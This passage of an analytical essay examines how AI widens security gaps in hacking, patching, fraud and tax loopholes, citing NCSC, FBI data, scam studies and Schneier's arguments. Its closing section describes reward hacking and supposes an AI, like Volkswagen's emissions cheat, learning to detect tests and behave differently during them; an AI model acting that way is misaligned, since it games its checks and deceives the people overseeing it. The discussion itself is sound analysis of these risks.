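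The NCSC says these attackers used tools originally designed for authorized security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They did not rely on anything like Mythos. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, but AI made the search for them faster, cheaper and more thorough. AI could find in minutes a forgotten digital key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

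This makes record patching less reassuring. Patches remove flaws in software, but no software maker can patch a key that a customer left where attackers could find it. Patches and successful attacks can both increase because they partly involve different weaknesses. The NCSC thinks established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and its *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed. That sounds more like Anderson's weak incentives than like slow adoption of a new technology.

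MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) disputes that AI has suddenly made attacks too fast for people to handle. The 2017 ransomware WannaCry spread without human help to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. Microsoft had patched the flaw it exploited about two months earlier, but many owners had not installed the patch. Speed and automation are therefore poor evidence of a new gap, and lower cost is better evidence because it lets more people attack and lets each of them try more targets. This is what Schneier means by a larger scope of defection.

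Whether attackers or defenders moved first depends on the technology. For AI that finds unknown flaws in software, selected defenders had the strongest model first and began responding before any documented wave of criminal use. For AI agents that carry out whole tasks, a criminal was using one by mid-2025, while in September 2026 Chismon still judged agentic defense not ready to be relied on, a gap of more than a year that had not yet closed. The fourth date, when the harm occurs, has not arrived for either technology.

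### The price of hurrying

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organizations to expose less to the Internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Patching this fast leaves little time to find out whether a patch breaks anything.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the race to patch flaws found by AI can cause new glitches. It describes a run of outages in November 2026 at companies and government bodies, including the National Security Agency, that appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. Microsoft blamed, in part, a failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network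 stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. The government saw no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. These explanations don't establish that haste caused any of the failures, but Microsoft's defective fix does illustrate the risk Chismon described, that a repair can bring down the system it was meant to improve.

A rough calculation shows why AI may have changed how quickly a company should install security patches. Suppose a company that installs a patch untested has a 2% chance of an outage costing $100,000, an expected loss of $2,000. Waiting two weeks for tests removes that risk but leaves a 0.1% chance of a break-in costing $1 million, an expected loss of $1,000, so the company should wait. If AI makes the break-in five times as likely, the expected loss from waiting rises to $5,000, and the company should install the patch at once. Real companies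 seldom know these chances, and a manager who expects to be blamed for an outage may wait anyway.

The volume of patches could also overload the people who install them, in which case faster change would make each gap longer. Bundling patches reduces the work somewhat, because an update with hundreds of fixes needs testing and installing only once, but a fault in any one fix can delay the rest.

Britain plans to respond with Cyber Shield, an NCSC program that would use agentic AI to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly describes paired "red" and "blue" agents that would look for weaknesses and defend against them, possibly without human intervention. Teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence* adds that organizations across the country could adopt approved tools and share threat intelligence.

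A common list of approved tools that every institution could order from would shorten the delay Schneier described and make it harder for attackers to move on to another target. But Chismon concedes that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defense safe enough to deploy, and the NCSC was still preparing a research agenda on the problem in September. An approved tool could still take down a hospital's network, and someone would have to take responsibility for it.

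## AI-enabled fraud and the exploiting of loopholes

Fraudsters exploit people's judgment, which cannot be fixed with a software patch that protects everyone who installs it. A bank that teaches one customer to distrust a voice on the telephone does not protect the next customer. Banks, telephone companies, online platforms, courts and police forces also share the work of stopping fraud, and few of them see a whole scam from the first message to the last payment. If slow institutions keep security gaps open, the gap in fraud should last a long time.

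Hayward and Maas (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and crime*, distinguish crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. A swindler who clones a voice commits a crime with AI, while someone who manipulates a bank's fraud-detection model commits a crime against AI. In a crime by AI, the system itself does the harmful thing, possibly without anyone asking it to. Cloned voices, fake videos and machine-written messages are tools for crimes with AI, so a human criminal still chose to adopt the technology, as Schneier's idea requires.

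### How well the deception works

The best experiment concerns romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone by text message for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told 22 participants that they would each chat with two people for a week. One was actually an AI agent set up to text like a human. The participants trusted the AI more, and 46% of them did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. Those percentages represent about ten people and four people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The experiment also tested only whether the AI could win trust, not whether it could get participants to hand over money.

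Machine-written phishing, or e-mail that tricks people into opening a harmful link or giving up a password, also does well. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people rated e-mails without knowing that the study was about AI. They found the AI-written phishing less suspicious than real phishing e-mails and, on average, less suspicious than the harmless e-mails mixed in with it. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) reports 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages with different amounts of personal detail. Participants chose to open the link in 36.9% of cases. The most personalized messages scored only 7.6 points higher for convincingness than the least personalized, on a 100-point scale. People rating messages for a study may behave differently with their own e-mail. But if personal detail adds so little, AI may help phishers more by making messages cheaper to produce than by making them more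 convincing.

Listening carefully doesn't seem to help against artificial voices. The 22 participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) heard the openings of scam calls and did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. The clips lasted 10 to 15 seconds, and the AI voices came from an ordinary commercial speech program, not one that clones a particular person's voice. A real call lasts longer, so the victim has more chances to notice something odd, but the caller also has more time to apply pressure.

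### Bureaucracies that adopt quickly

Criminals were using these tools before researchers measured how well they work. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from Southeast Asian compounds that run romance-baiting scams. The group included 115 low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 people in more senior or specialized roles. They said AI was already widely used, for example to translate messages. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked only on finding victims and winning their trust, which the experiment suggests AI could take over.

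Unlike Schneier's lone bank robber, these scammers work in companies with personnel departments, training courses, quotas and several layers of management, yet they still adopted AI early. Size and hierarchy therefore can't be the only things that slow institutions down. A scam company that tests a new chatbot risks losing a few victims, whereas a bank that tests a new way of blocking payments risks stopping its customers' wages. However, Gressel and colleagues suggest that the syndicates may be slow to automate fully because their present system, which relies on forced labor, is already very profitable.

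*LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (Schneier, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had disrupted a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT, though Schneier didn't connect the case with the security gap. The network's members posed as lovers, investment experts and police officers, and generated images of forged passports and legal notices. AI's role in this case is unusually certain because OpenAI itself identified it.

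Screening conversations one at a time would probably have missed much of this. Gressel and colleagues tested three widely used safety filters on romance-baiting conversations, and the filters flagged none, since befriending someone looks harmless. An AI company can look for suspicious patterns across many accounts, but only while the scammers keep using its service.

### How much of the loss is due to AI

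The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a million complaints in 2025, of which 22,364 were "AI related," according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Losses in the AI-related complaints came to $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to Internet crime. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Businesses lost about $30 million to fraudulent e-mails and calls involving AI, and victims lost over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which the caller may imitate the voice of a relative in trouble.

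A complaint counts as "AI related" if it merely mentions AI. The count can therefore include someone who invested in a bogus AI company, even if the scammer never used AI, but it misses someone who wrote to a chatbot for months without realizing it. The FBI argues that many victims don't realize AI was involved, citing total investment scam losses of more than $8 billion. That is plausible, but the figure doesn't show it, since the other scams may have used no AI.

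The Consumer Federation of America estimates losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation scaled up the FBI's data to account for unreported crimes. Its figures for all online crime and for AI-enabled fraud are both about seven times the FBI's, so the AI figure is not independent evidence of how often criminals use AI.

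Nor does the growth of fraud show AI's effect. The FBI's totals, with the yearly change worked out from them, are:

| Year | Reported losses | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

In percentage terms, losses grew fastest before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 gave criminals a convenient chatbot. Even if AI had caused all of the $893 million in losses, and all of it was new in 2025, it would account for only about a fifth of that year's increase. Undetected uses of AI would raise that share, and scams that would have succeeded without AI would lower it.

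### Following the money

Institutions can sometimes stop a fraudulent payment, even though they can't fix a victim's judgment with a software patch. In 2018 the FBI set up a Recovery Asset Team, which asks banks to freeze stolen money before the thief moves it on. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze 58% of the money.

In March 2025, for example, an elderly person in Missouri who was about to close on a property followed e-mailed instructions and wired over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The team had the account frozen. A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The team found the earlier case in its records and alerted the bank, and the Oregon office's bank recalled the money. These responses required records, contacts at many banks and the authority to ask for a freeze, which organized defenders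 have and a lone swindler lacks. Nobody had to work out whether a person or a machine had written the e-mails.

The FBI's Operation Level Up intervenes earlier. Agents identify people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam and warn them. They warned 3,780 people in 2025, and 78% of these had no idea that anyone was cheating them. The operation can be followed through the four dates, although the technology is cryptocurrency and not AI:

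1. Bitcoin, the first successful cryptocurrency, became available in 2009.
2. Criminals were using cryptocurrency by 2017 at the latest, when the FBI's count of such complaints begins.
3. Operation Level Up began in January 2024.
4. The harm has not fallen. Losses to cryptocurrency investment scams reached $7.2 billion in 2025, 25% more than in 2024.

The operation seems to work for the people it reaches, but it reaches too few. The FBI received 61,559 complaints about these scams in 2025, about 16 for every person it warned. It estimates that the warnings saved $226 million that year, about 3% of the reported losses, though this requires guessing how much more the victims would have sent.

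The FBI's report was the first in its 25 years to treat AI complaints as a separate category, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. With only one year of figures, nobody can tell whether AI-related losses are rising or falling.

### Are police and the law behind?

In November 2025, Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* reported that police training, laws and cross-border tools were not keeping up with AI crime. The claim came from two futurists, Ian Khan and Marc Goodman, who said that few police academies teach cadets to recognize AI or computer crimes. They may well be right, but the article doesn't say how many academies do. It mentions that Miami Dade College would be among the first to train cadets with an AI assistant, which is useful but a different skill from investigating a cloned voice.

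The FBI and Indian police carried out 13 joint operations against fraudulent call centers in 2025, leading to about 175 arrests. Yet reported losses from the impersonation of government officials, one of the call centers' main tricks, nearly doubled that year, from $406 million to $798 million. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of romance-baiting scammers are ever caught, a risk low enough that a syndicate can accept it.

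The complaint about laws is weaker, because stealing money by deception is illegal whether or not the thief uses AI. Dickinson (2026) goes further in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that new technologies regularly frighten lawmakers into passing brittle rules, which displace older principles and protect established companies. His argument is good when applied to the crime of fraud itself, but the law also decides who bears the loss, and that affects how hard institutions try to prevent fraud. A bank that has to refund defrauded customers has more reason to question a strange payment than one that does not.

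### Loopholes in the tax code

Schneier's argument about AI reaches well beyond crime. His 2021 report *The Coming AI Hackers*, which he summarized in *When AIs Start Hacking*, predicted that AI would find and exploit vulnerabilities in social, economic and political systems at unprecedented speed. He returned to the subject in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, an essay based on his August 2026 speech to the DEF CON hacking conference. He argues there that the tax code is a kind of program, its loopholes are vulnerabilities, and tax avoidance strategies are exploits. A "hack" in his sense follows a system's rules while defeating their purpose.

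In 2021 Schneier thought that the ambiguity of most human rules would protect them from AI for a while. AI had found its cleverest tricks in games and simulations, where a computer could check every move against exact rules. He considered tax and finance more exposed because their rules are more exact and easier for a computer to check. Language models have since weakened the protection that ambiguity gave, because they can work directly from the text of a law.

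In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested AI models on 36 known American tax-avoidance strategies. They wrote out each strategy step by step, with the laws it relied on, which took at least nine hours of expert work per strategy. They then asked the models to check the strategies, fill in missing steps and invent whole strategies from the same laws. Most results were mediocre. When the researchers ruined each strategy by replacing one step, an expert would have rejected all 36, but OpenAI's o3 still judged 12 potentially viable and Anthropic's Claude 4 judged 20 potentially viable.

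But an older model, o1-preview, produced a strategy that works and appears to be new. One success among many failures may be enough for a tax lawyer, who can discard the failures. Checking the strategies is expensive, but a single good loophole can save a rich client far more than the checking costs. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, so the results understate what AI can do now. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that Schneier also cites research in which language models found previously unrecorded vulnerabilities in German law. He is confident that major investment banks are secretly searching tax codes with AI, though he offers no evidence.

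### Can legislatures keep up?

Tax agencies can run the same search. Blair-Stanek and colleagues worked partly to help governments find avoidance strategies and shut them down. Schneier accepts that AI may help defenders in this way but thinks legislatures are far too slow to use what it finds. If AI helps people find loopholes ten times as fast and the legislature still takes just as long to close each one, ten times as many will eventually be open at once.

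Legal systems have a defense that this arithmetic leaves out. *Can we rely on law*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, points to broad principles such as "substance over form," which lets a court judge a transaction by what it does instead of how the documents describe it. One such principle can defeat many loopholes, including some that nobody has found yet. Software has no close equivalent, because a computer can't refuse to run a program for violating the spirit of the code.

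But the principle helps only if someone challenges the transaction. Blair-Stanek and colleagues explain that a disclosed strategy with a "reasonable basis" in law may escape penalties even if it would lose in court. Taxpayers who use such a strategy hope no auditor will examine it. If AI produces far more of these strategies and the number of auditors stays the same, more strategies will go unchallenged.

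Some delays are caused by lobbying rather than slowness. Schneier mentions a loophole that several administrations tried and failed to close because legislators gave in to lobbyists. Everyone involved knew about it, so a faster way of finding loopholes would not have changed a vote. In Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* (2025), the problem starts while a bill is being written, when powerful interests use AI to add loopholes that they can later exploit and that human readers won't notice.

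### An attacker who may not exist

Schneier makes his argument about loopholes in terms of hacking, so comparing it with the security gap is an inference. The two are similar in that someone benefits from a new technology first, and the harm continues until a slow body responds. But an investment bank with a tax department needs budgets, approvals and legal advice, just as a police force does, so it lacks the agility of an outsider. The same bank may both freeze a swindler's account and search for tax loopholes, which would make it an institution in the first case and a defector in the second.

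A bank that uses a legal loophole hasn't defected if defecting means breaking a group's rules, but it probably has if defecting means acting against the group's interest for the sake of a competing one. Schneier's argument depends on the second definition, which is harder to apply because people disagree about what the group's interest is. For example, the designers of a tax break may have wanted the result that its critics call a loophole.

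Schneier worries most about AIs exploiting loopholes when nobody intended them to. AIs often engage in "reward hacking," achieving the goal their designers gave them in a way the designers didn't want. One researcher tried to train a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, and it learned to drive backward because it had no sensors at the back. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them, and nobody found out for years. Schneier thinks an AI told to maximize performance and pass the test might find the same trick without its programmers knowing.

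In his example, the delay has a different source. The police in his getaway-car story knew about the robberies, but here a regulator can't respond until someone notices the harm, and the company responsible may not have noticed it either. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, published in September 2026, Schneier objects to describing such systems as "going rogue" because it shifts responsibility away from the people who instructed them, often the AI companies. A company whose AI has lowered its tax bill otherwise has little reason to ask how, but holding those people responsible would give them a reason to look for unwanted tricks before a regulator does.
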